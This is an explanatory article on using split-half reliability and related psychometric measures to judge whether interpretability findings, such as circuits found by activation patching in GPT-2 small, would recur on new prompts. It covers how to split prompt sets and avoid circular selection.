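# Split-half reliability as a standard for interpretability findings

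## Interpretability claims and the prompts behind them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers design the training process but don't specify what the network learns, and training produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. To find out what some of those numbers do, researchers run a set of sentences through the network, record its internal activity, and report that a certain part does a certain job. Split-half reliability, a measure psychologists devised for written tests, checks whether the two halves of that set lead to the same conclusion.

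### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the design for newcomers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn updates these lists. Within a layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers a model computes on a given text are called its activations.

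A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward part, and it takes a new value at every token. A typical claim is that some neuron detects French text. A researcher arrives at such a claim by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages where the neuron's values are highest, and looking for what they have in common. Rai and colleagues quote one team's instructions to its human labellers, under which a neuron counts as interpretable if a single rule or category explains at least 80% of its strongest firings.

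A neuron's label depends on which passages the researcher searched. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who had searched only Korean and French pages would have called it a Korean neuron.

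Because many neurons respond to such mixtures, researchers often study features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, or a fixed pattern across many neurons, that researchers take to represent one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a direction that researchers could use to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. The survey cautions that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

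Researchers seldom know in advance which directions to look for, and a sparse autoencoder supplies candidates. It is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one token, each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength at the token, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match x closely while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They claimed that the typical feature in this dictionary is interpretable, and more interpretable than the model's neurons.

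An attention head, one unit of the attention part, assigns weights for each token to that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from the tokens with large weights. One well-known claim is that certain heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, copy a person's name to the position where the model predicts it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, including the name-copying heads. "Component" here means a neuron, head, feature, or edge (a connection between parts).

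### How a set of prompts becomes a finding

Wang and colleagues studied a task they called indirect object identification. The model receives a prompt (an input text) such as "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The rule is simply to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To produce many prompts, they wrote 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for two names and usually a place and an object, and filled the slots at random. They drew the names from a list of 100 and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The prompts on which a researcher makes a finding are that finding's prompt set. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adopts it partly because the right answer is a single token and the template varies in controlled ways.

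Once researchers have the prompts, they score every component, usually by activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure and its pitfalls. The following example uses one pair of prompts and invented numbers.

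1. Run the model on "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.
2. Run it on "Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved from the second prompt, and let the rest of the model compute as usual. Suppose that "Mary" now leads by only 1.

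The head's importance score on this pair is the patched result minus the original result, 1 − 3 = −2. In symbols, S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x), where e is the component and x and x′ are the two prompts. Y is the measure of output, here the lead of "Mary" over "John". A score far from zero means the head carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the third step for each of the 144 heads.

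Even with a single pair of prompts, what patching traces depends on how the two differ. The two prompts above contain the same names in the same opening positions, so patching traces which name is the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the second prompt instead had Alice and Bob in the same roles, patching would trace where the model represents the names themselves. The direction of the swap also matters. Putting activity from the altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

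*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, uses one prompt pair, which is enough for a demonstration, but notes that researchers use many. Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over more than 200 pairs, using a variant called path patching, which they used to isolate each head's direct effect on the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them pushed the answer towards the correct name and two pushed against it.

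A high score shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues next examined how the three helpful heads behave. These heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. In a separate test of copying, the name given to each head was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team therefore named them Name Mover Heads. They then traced backwards to the heads that influence the Name Movers, and repeated this process until they had 26 heads in seven classes.

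Wang and colleagues had to use judgement in deciding which heads to keep. When they disabled all three Name Movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit, choosing those whose effect exceeded 2%, and described the choice as arbitrary.

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, which removes the information specific to any one prompt. The full model favoured the correct name by 3.56 logits on average, and the circuit's average differed from that by 0.46, so they put the circuit at 87% of the model's performance. Like the importance scores, this figure is an average over prompts from the same templates.

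### A sample of prompts and a claim about all of them

The templates can generate far more prompts than anyone patches. With 100 names, and 20 words each for place and object, a template with all four slots yields nearly 4 million different prompts. The 15 templates, each in two orders of the names, yield roughly 100 million. A few hundred pairs are a tiny sample of these, but the published claim is about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and doesn't mention which names were sampled.

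In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a component's average importance over the whole population of prompt pairs as the quantity to estimate. Nobody can compute it, so researchers use the average over their sample as an estimate and apply a selection rule to the estimates to get a circuit. Barez and colleagues, however, distinguish circuits for a whole task from circuits that explain the model's response to one prompt. A claim about the second kind involves no sample unless someone extends it to other prompts.

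The population a claim covers also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the distribution of the prompts used, and Wang and colleagues' results show that one added sentence can be enough to change that behaviour. They inserted a short sentence that repeats the other name. For example, between the opening about John and Mary's trip to the store and the part where John hands over the milk, they added that Mary had a good day. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead, as a control, caused no such rise. One class of heads in the circuit, which normally attends to the repeated "John", also partly attended to the second "Mary". This pattern could not have appeared in the original prompt set, where no prompt repeated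 that name. A random sample of the sentences these 15 templates can produce is therefore weak evidence about English sentences with an indirect object in general.

A network with fixed weights performs the same computation every time it receives the same prompt, unlike a person, who will give somewhat different answers when taking the same test twice. A patching score for a fixed pair of prompts and a fixed component is therefore exactly repeatable, but the choice of prompts changes from one study to the next.

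Suppose a head's score has magnitude 0.6 on every prompt that mentions John first and 0.2 on every prompt that mentions Mary first, and a researcher includes a head in the circuit if its average magnitude is above 0.4. On a set of 100 prompts in which 70 mention John first, the head averages 0.48 and is included. On another set of 100 in which 30 do, it averages 0.32 and is excluded. Neither analysis contains an error, and rerunning either one on the same prompts would give the same answer.

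Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that they varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations often close to half the mean. With that much variation, and if the prompts are independent, an average over 200 prompts would typically differ from the population value by about 4%, and an average over ten by about 16%. An error of a few per cent doesn't matter for a component far above the cut-off, but it can determine whether a component near the cut-off is included, which is one way different samples can yield visibly different circuits.

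### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish a measurement's reliability from its validity. A measurement is reliable to the extent that the differences it shows would recur if someone repeated it with new material of the same kind. It is valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

A school might give newly arrived immigrant children a 40-word English spelling test and record the marks as a measure of intelligence. Marks on the odd-numbered words would agree closely with marks on the even-numbered ones, since a child who knows little English will do badly on both. The test would be reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of intelligence, because the marks mostly reflect how much English each child has encountered. Adding another 40 words would not fix that.

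A network's circuit can also be stable without reproducing the model's behavior. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models that grade texts. For each task, the study split the prompt pairs into two halves, scored the model's connections on each half, and compared the top-scoring connections. For open-ended grading by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the two halves gave much the same circuit, but its faithfulness was close to zero, meaning that its connections did not reproduce the grading on their own. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat stability and causal validity as separate dimensions of evaluation. Stability still matters, because if a circuit changes with each new draw of prompts, researchers have little reason to call any one version the model's mechanism.

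Split-half reliability addresses the first of the psychologists' questions without a second prompt set. The researcher divides the existing prompts into two halves, analyzes each separately, and compares the results. The comparison can use the scores of all components or the lists of components that survive selection. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) compares scores by measuring the effect of every attention head on each half of a body of text and correlating the two sets of scores across heads. If both halves are random draws from the same population, the disagreement between their results indicates how much a finding from that many prompts would shift with fresh ones. Because each half contains fewer prompts than the full set, the raw agreement tends to understate the reliability of scores from the full set. Psychologists have a formula that corrects for this.

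## The reliability formulas and what they assume

The correction is part of classical test theory, which goes back to a 1904 paper by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), Spearman divided an observed score into a true score and an error in that paper, and introduced parallel tests as a way to measure reliability. The standard formulas follow from those two ideas and a few assumptions about the errors. Psychologists wrote the formulas for people taking tests, and some of the assumptions hold better or worse for a network than for a person.

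### True scores and errors

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates the idea with students who report their ages but first flip a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every single answer is wrong. If each student answers ten times with a fresh flip each time, though, the average comes close to the real age. In symbols,

x = t + e

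where x is the observed score, t the true score and e the error. By definition, t is the average of a person's observed scores over endless repetitions, which makes "true" a technical word. If every student also took a year off every answer, all the true scores would be a year too low, and no amount of repetition would reveal it.

The errors average zero whatever the true score, so they are unrelated to it, and the variances of the two parts add up. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how widely scores spread.) Reliability is the true part's share of the total:

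reliability = Var(t) / Var(x) = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

The coin adds a variance of 1 to the answers. In a school where the real ages have a variance of 3, the answers have a reliability of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In a single class where the ages have a variance of 0.1, the reliability is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, although the coin is the same.

Nobody observes t directly, so Spearman used a second test. Two tests are parallel if each person has the same true score on both, and if the errors are equally large on both and unrelated to each other. Then the two sets of scores have only t in common. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals Var(t), and their correlation equals Var(t)/Var(x), which is the reliability. According to the chapter, a researcher with only two tests has to assume they are parallel, because two variances and one covariance are too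 few numbers to check it. With four tests the researcher can check the assumption, and someone with several hundred prompts can split them into quarters as easily as halves.

### Components as people, prompts as test items

To apply the scheme to a network, let components take the place of people and prompts the place of test items.

| Written test | Network |
|---|---|
| A person | A component, such as one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads |
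| An item | A prompt, or a pair of prompts for patching |
| The person's result on one item | The component's importance score on one prompt |
| The mark on the whole test | The average importance over the prompt set |
| The true score | The average importance over all prompts of that kind |

The true score is then the quantity that Méloux and colleagues set out to estimate, and the error is the difference between the sample average and the population average. Reliability describes a collection of components, and a single head has none because there is no variation between heads for the measurement to reproduce.

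The rows and columns can also be assigned differently. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review work in which the test-takers are whole models, which answer questionnaires about personality or values. A model could answer such a questionnaire consistently even if the importance scores of its heads changed with every new set of prompts, so a reliability figure means little unless the reader knows what the rows and columns represent.

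The analogy is imperfect because a student's mark doesn't normally depend on what the other students know, while attention heads are part of one computation and can compensate for one another. When Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Mover heads, for example, backup heads compensated for them. The 144 heads therefore provide less independent information than 144 students would, which makes a correlation across them less certain.

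Giving the same test twice achieves nothing here, although it is the obvious way to check a measurement on people. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, distinguished several quantities that psychologists had all called reliability. A coefficient of stability is the correlation between two sittings of the same test, some time apart. A coefficient of equivalence is the correlation between two different forms of a test at one sitting. A coefficient of precision, a name Cronbach took from an earlier author, is the correlation between two sittings of the same test when the interval between them shrinks to zero.

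A fixed network gives exactly the same scores every time, so stability and precision both equal 1, however many prompts are in the set. Cronbach doubted that precision was of practical use even in testing people, because the items on a test are always a sample and nobody cares about performance on those items alone. With a coefficient of equivalence, the peculiarities of individual items count as error, and they are the only source of error in a fixed network.

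Chance can still enter through the way a researcher scores the output. Ye and colleagues explain that a model produces the same text every time if it always picks its most probable next token, but not if it samples from its probabilities. Importance scores computed from logits involve no sampling, but scores computed from generated text may, and rerunning those that do would be informative. Cronbach (1978) described his own coefficient as the consistency of persons over items with the occasion held fixed. By then he had moved on to generalizability theory, which handles several sources of error at once.

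### From half a prompt set to a whole one

Spearman and the psychologist William Brown each published the correction for length in 1910, Brown in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910). The derivation takes a few lines. Let T be the variance of the true scores on one half and E the variance of the errors on it, and suppose that the other half is parallel. The correlation between the halves is

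r = T / (T + E)

Now add the two half-scores together. The true part doubles, so its variance quadruples to 4T. The errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so their variance only doubles, to 2E. The reliability of the whole is therefore

4T / (4T + 2E) = 2T / (2T + E) = 2r / (1 + r)

where the last step divides top and bottom by T + E. With k parallel parts in place of two, the true variance grows to k²T and the error variance to kE, which gives the general Spearman–Brown formula:

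reliability of k parts = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Importance scores are usually averages, not sums, but dividing every score by the same number leaves correlations unchanged.

Suppose a researcher scores all 144 heads on 200 prompts, splits the prompts into two sets of 100, and finds a correlation of 0.60 between the two lists of scores. The reliability of the scores from all 200 is 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75. To find out how many prompts a reliability R would take, solve the formula for k:

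k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The full set of 200 prompts has a reliability of r = 0.75, so reaching 0.90 requires a set k = 0.90 × 0.25 / (0.75 × 0.10) = 3 times as long, or 600 prompts.

| Prompts | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each further gain in reliability requires more additional prompts than the one before. The formula also applies to smaller sets of prompts. With k = 1/200, the predicted reliability of scores from a single prompt is about 0.015. A patching result from one pair of prompts may be exactly right about that pair but provide almost no information about the ranking of heads in general.

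The prediction assumes that the added prompts are of the same kind as the original ones. If the researcher reaches 600 by writing new templates, the added prompts are not parallel to the old ones, and the true reliability could be above or below 0.90.

### All the splits at once

A set of prompts can be split in half in many ways, and the splits don't all give the same reliability estimate. Here are invented importance scores for four heads on four prompts, in tenths of a logit.

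| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Head B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Head C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Head D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If prompts 1 and 2 form one half and prompts 3 and 4 the other, the heads average 4, 4, 2 and 2 in both halves, so the correlation and the corrected reliability are both 1. If prompt 1 is paired with prompt 3 or prompt 4 instead, the halves correlate at 1/3, which the Spearman–Brown formula corrects to 0.50. A researcher who tried only the first split would report perfect reliability.

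Cronbach's alpha removes the dependence on one split. For n prompts,

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the prompts' variances / variance of the totals)

Each prompt's scores have a variance of 2 across the four heads, and the heads' totals (16, 16, 8 and 8) have a variance of 16. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 8/16), or 0.67, which is the mean of the three splits' coefficients (1, 0.50 and 0.50). Cronbach proved that alpha equals this mean in general. The covariance between the halves determines a split's coefficient, and a random split puts any two items in opposite halves with probability n/(2(n − 1)). Averaging over all splits therefore gives every pair of items the same weight, and the average reduces to alpha.

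The proof uses a version of the split-half coefficient that allows the two halves to have unequal variances. Cortina (1993) notes that alpha equals the mean of the Spearman–Brown values only if all items have the same standard deviation, as the four prompts here do. Otherwise alpha is smaller.

A single split can mislead more on some tests than on others. Cronbach had the answers of 200 ninth-grade boys to a 60-item test of mechanical reasoning, for which alpha was 0.81. Fifteen random splits gave values from 0.78 to 0.86. For a ten-item morale scale with an alpha of 0.72, all 126 possible splits gave values from 0.61 to 0.80. Matching the halves in difficulty and content raised the average by about 0.01 on the first test and 0.02 on the second, which Cronbach considered too little to matter.

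An intraclass correlation (ICC) reaches the same quantity from another direction, by comparing the variation between the things measured with the variation between repeated measurements of each. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, which checks how well human raters agree about individual chimpanzees, gives two common forms:

ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE)

ICC(3,k) = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

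For a network, k is the number of prompts. MSB, the mean square between components, reflects how far apart the components' averages are. MSE, the mean square for error, reflects the scatter that remains after subtracting each component's average and each prompt's average. In the table of four heads, MSB is 5.33 and MSE is 1.78. The first form gives 0.33, the reliability of scores from a single prompt. The second gives 0.67, the reliability of the average over all four prompts, which equals alpha. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to 0.33 with k = 4 also gives 0.67.

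ICCs can detect a shift in scores between halves that a correlation misses. Suppose three heads score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one half of the prompts, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the other. The correlation is perfect, and so is a consistency ICC, which ignores a shift common to all components. An absolute-agreement ICC counts the shift as disagreement. The shift matters when a researcher selects components by a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.25, the researcher would select one head using the first half and two using the second. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing the different forms of ICC side by side. Nearly equal values mean there is no systematic shift, while a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC means there is one.

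### Error in one score and in comparisons between scores

A reliability of 0.75 doesn't say directly how far off any one score might be. For that, psychologists use the standard error of measurement, the typical size of e, which follows from the definition of reliability:

standard error of measurement = SD of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

If importance scores across heads have a standard deviation of 0.20 logits and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 0.20 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.10 logits. A head that scores 0.35 is half a standard error above a cut-off of 0.30, so measurement error could easily account for the difference.

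That head's true score is probably below the cut-off. Extreme scores tend to include error that pushed them away from the mean, so the best linear estimate of a true score moves the observed score towards the mean in proportion to the reliability. If the average head scores 0.05, the estimate for this one is 0.05 + 0.75 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.275. This method suits scores with a bell-shaped distribution, but when most importance scores lie near zero and a few are very large, it pulls the large ones down too far.

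The formula for the standard error also assigns every component the same error. Méloux and colleagues found that the spread across prompts grew with a connection's mean score, so a single figure is too large for components with low mean scores and too small for those with high ones. Network researchers can do better than psychologists because they have every component's score on every prompt. If the prompts are independent, they can calculate a separate standard error for each component by dividing its standard deviation across prompts by the square root of the number of prompts.

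Error also weakens the correlation between two different measures, an effect that Spearman called attenuation. Independent errors leave the covariance of two measures alone but widen the spread of each, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose the heads' importance in finding indirect objects has a true correlation of 0.80 with their importance in another task, and the two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60. The observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.54. A researcher could easily conclude that the model uses partly different heads for the two tasks, even though much of the gap between 0.54 and 1 comes from having too few prompts.

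Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used this reasoning to judge image models that predict how authentic people find a picture. They randomly split 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' average ratings across images, repeated this 20 times, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the average correlation. Here the images correspond to the people taking a test, and the raters correspond to the test items. Even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with the ratings no higher than the square root of the resulting reliability, and several models reached about 80% of that limit.

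They also trained each model ten times, with seeds that fixed the initial weights and the order of the training images. They took the average correlation between the ten sets of predictions as the model's reliability, and used the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities as an adjusted ceiling. Repetition was informative here because each training run produced a different network.

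Psychologists disagree about whether to use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true correlation. The textbook chapter cites Schmidt and Hunter as saying that researchers should correct all measures this way, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh as preferring to model the true scores explicitly. When reliabilities are low, the division magnifies any error in estimating them, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

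### Halves that are not equivalent

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that both halves have the same variance. This assumption can fail in a network if one half happens to contain prompts on which the model is more confident, so that patching has larger effects. Cronbach calculated that if the halves correlate at 0.60 and one has a standard deviation 1.5 times the other's, the formula overstates reliability by about 5%. The overstatement is well under 1% when the standard deviations are within 10% of each other.

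Differences in content between the halves distort the estimate far more. The textbook chapter gives the example of a 12-item test in which all the items share a general factor, and groups of six, four and two items each share an additional factor. The items can be read as 12 prompts from three templates. If each half has three prompts from the first template, two from the second and one from the third, the halves correlate at 0.82, which gives a reliability of 0.90. If one half has all six prompts from the first template and the other half has the rest, the estimated reliability of the same test is 0.54.

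Both numbers are correct, but for different claims. The 0.90 estimates how well the scores would recur on new prompts from the same three templates. The 0.54 is closer to what a researcher could expect on new templates, because the second pair of halves shares only the general factor, which accounts for 54% of the variance in total scores. Cronbach showed that different splits of one test give widely different coefficients when a few group factors influence a large fraction of the items, and a prompt set built from a handful of templates is much like such a test.

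### Errors that both halves share

If the two halves share an error, it raises their correlation as if it were true score. For example, suppose each half-score has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is true variance, 0.2 is error common to both halves and 0.4 is error specific to that half. The halves correlate at 0.6, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.75. The correct reliability is 0.50, because the total score has a variance of 3.2, of which 1.6 is true variance.

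Shared errors can arise from routine choices in the analysis. If a researcher scores both halves by replacing a head's output with its average over the whole prompt set, any error in that average affects both scores. Errors are also shared when one half contains near-copies of prompts in the other.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text in front of 1,690 benchmark questions to test whether a language model's accuracy changed most on the questions it was already unsure about. Their measures of accuracy change and uncertainty both used the same trials without the added text, so a run of lucky answers affected both. One rank correlation computed this way was 0.66. When they estimated the two measures from separate trials, the correlation was 0.21.

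### A few extreme components

Outliers strongly affect correlations, and importance scores have outliers, such as the Name Movers. If three of 144 heads score 1.0 on both halves of a prompt set, and the other 141 have true scores of zero plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the halves correlate at about 0.89 and the corrected reliability is 0.94. Yet the order of the other 141 heads is random, so the two halves would almost certainly rank different heads as the fourth most important.

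Replacing the scores with ranks reduces the outliers' weight, and in this example the correlation falls to about 0.06. Which figure is the fairer summary depends on the finding. A finding that three particular heads are responsible for the behavior is highly reproducible, and the rank correlation is low only because of the other heads. But the 0.94 is badly misleading if the finding is a circuit of 26 heads, because 23 of them would come from the part of the list whose order is random.

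### Precise scores with low reliability

The single class of students had a reliability of only 0.09 because its members were nearly the same age. Psychologists have met the same problem in some of their best-established experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they take longer to name blue ink when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* explains that this effect shows up clearly even in small samples, yet people's individual scores often correlate poorly from one session to the next. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this phenomenon in *The reliability paradox*.

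*Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that an effect is easiest to detect in a group when everyone shows it to about the same degree, so experimenters have favoured tasks on which people hardly differ. Reliability tends to be low on those tasks because variance between people is the numerator of the reliability formula.

The same can happen with components. Suppose eight backup heads have true effects that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.01. Each standard error is about 5% of the effect, so all eight effects are clearly above zero, but the reliability across the eight is 0.50. Across all 144 heads, whose true effects might have a standard deviation of 0.20, the same prompts and standard errors give a reliability above 0.99. The low coefficient for the eight would be a reason to distrust any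 ranking among them, but the standard errors would still support the claim that all eight contribute.

One common explanation of the paradox does not apply to basic activation patching. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* reports that researchers often blame difference scores, which subtract a person's score in a control condition from their score in the experimental one. Each person has a separate control score, so the subtraction can remove real differences between people but keep the errors in both scores. A patching score is also a difference, but on any given prompt the original output is the same for every head. Subtracting it therefore shifts all the heads equally and does not change the correlation between halves. The problem would return if a researcher subtracted each head's importance on a control task from its importance on the main one.

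Psychologists have had some success raising reliability by redesigning tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions that push people to process the conflicting information. Two of these versions gave reliable individual differences in under 100 trials each. An interpretability researcher could likewise look for prompts on which the backup heads behave differently from one another. The resulting scores would describe the heads' importance on those prompts, but the original claim may have been about a different population of prompts.

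## How to split the prompts and compare the two halves

The reliability formulas take two lists of scores. To get those lists from a network and compare them, a researcher has to decide what to divide, how much of the analysis to repeat and how to measure agreement. A poor choice can make pure noise look reproducible. The steps are the same for heads, edges, neurons and features.

1. Write down the claim before looking at either half. It might be a ranking of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 of them, or the size of one head's effect. State which prompts it covers.
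2. Choose the unit to split: the prompt, the template, the topic or the source document. Keep everything that belongs to one unit in the same half.
3. Divide the units at random into two equal halves, and repeat this many times with a new random division each time.
4. Rerun the whole analysis on each half separately, including any averages that the patching needs and any cut-off that depends on the data.
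5. Measure the agreement between the two results, with a rank correlation for scores or the Jaccard index for selected sets.
6. Work out how much agreement chance alone would produce between sets of the same size from the same candidates.
7. Correct correlations for length with the Spearman–Brown formula. Leave Jaccard values as they are, and report how many units each half contained.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* follows most of this procedure. For each model and grading task, it split the prompt pairs at random ten times. It also capped the number of pairs per task at the same level for every model, at 145 for grammar judgements and 186 for judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Without the cap, a model could have looked more stable only because it had more pairs.

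Repeating the split keeps the result from depending on any single division, but it adds no data. Ten thousand splits of 200 prompts all reuse the same 200 prompts, so their results are correlated. The spread of those results shows how much the answer depends on the division, and it is not a standard error.

### Which prompts belong together

Near-duplicate prompts are the easiest way to get a falsely high result. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts and adds a near-copy of each, such as by changing "shop" to "store". Suppose also that all heads are equally important, so any difference between their scores is error. Each prompt has the same error as its copy, with a variance of 1.

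A random split divides about 50 of the 100 pairs between the halves and leaves about 25 complete pairs in each half. In each half's total, the divided pairs contribute a variance of 50 and the complete pairs contribute 25 × 4 = 100, because doubling an error quadruples its variance. The halves share only the divided pairs, so they correlate at 50/150, or 0.33, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.50. Keeping each prompt with its copy would have given a correlation of about zero. An odd–even split of a list in which every copy follows its original would have given a correlation of 1.

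Pseudoreplication is the statistical mistake of treating observations as independent when they are not. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found this mistake in 12% of the papers. Another 36% were suspected of it but did not describe their methods clearly enough to tell.

Prompts from one template are partial copies of one another, and whether that matters depends on the claim.

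| Unit kept whole | What agreement between halves supports |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The result would recur on new prompts from the same templates |
| Template | It would recur on new sentence patterns for the same task |
| Topic | It would recur on new subject matter |
| Source document | It would recur on text from other documents |

The last row matters most for neurons and features, which researchers usually study on running text. Two passages from one legal contract share vocabulary, layout and subject, so a feature that responds to the contract will respond to both passages.

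*Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional connectivity in the brain*, a precedent from research on people, split its participants in half 10,000 times and kept members of each family together. It standardized the test half with the training half's averages and standard deviations, so that no information passed between them.

Keeping larger units whole leaves fewer units to split. Fifteen templates make one half of seven and one of eight, so a single unusual template can change the result noticeably. The length correction also changes meaning when templates are the unit. Doubling the length then means doubling the number of templates, and adding a thousand prompts from the existing templates would not count.

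Assigning prompts to halves at random is safer than cutting the list in the middle. In *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, Raju (2026) split the same mouse brain recordings in two ways, one that separated early trials from late ones and one that mixed them across both halves. Mixing raised the agreement between halves by 0.027, which is a lot in data whose average reliability was only 0.04. A fixed network doesn't drift as a mouse brain does, but prompt files often list one template after another, so cutting such a file in the middle unintentionally splits the prompts by template.

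### Selecting on one half and testing on the other

Step 4 requires the researcher to repeat everything, including the choice of components. Brain-imaging researchers learned why through a public dispute about their methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and a paper usually reports on a few of them. An analysis is circular if researchers use the same data to select the voxels and to measure the effect in them.

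*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how selecting voxels before splitting the data can inflate a classifier's accuracy. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scanning runs to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the team replaced the brain data with random numbers.

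Selecting voxels using only the training runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to 50%, the chance level. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had come entirely from how the voxels were selected. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

A researcher with a list of ten important heads could easily make the same mistake by checking whether those ten have reliable scores. Suppose again that all 144 heads have a true importance of zero, and that the ten are those with the largest absolute scores on the full prompt set. A head makes this list mainly when its errors in the two halves have the same sign. The two halves then correlate at about 0.67 across the ten heads, which gives a corrected reliability of 0.80 even though the scores are all noise. If the researcher had kept only the ten highest positive scores, the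 correlation would be strongly negative, because a head with a middling score on one half needs a very high score on the other to make the list.

Selecting heads and measuring their effects on the same prompts also inflates the effect sizes. If the scores from one half have a standard error of 0.05, the top ten of these 144 useless heads will average about 0.095 on the prompts used to select them, and about zero on the other half. The remedy is to select heads on one half, measure their effects on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone each time. The two rounds may therefore test different heads, so the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not the effect of one fixed list of heads.

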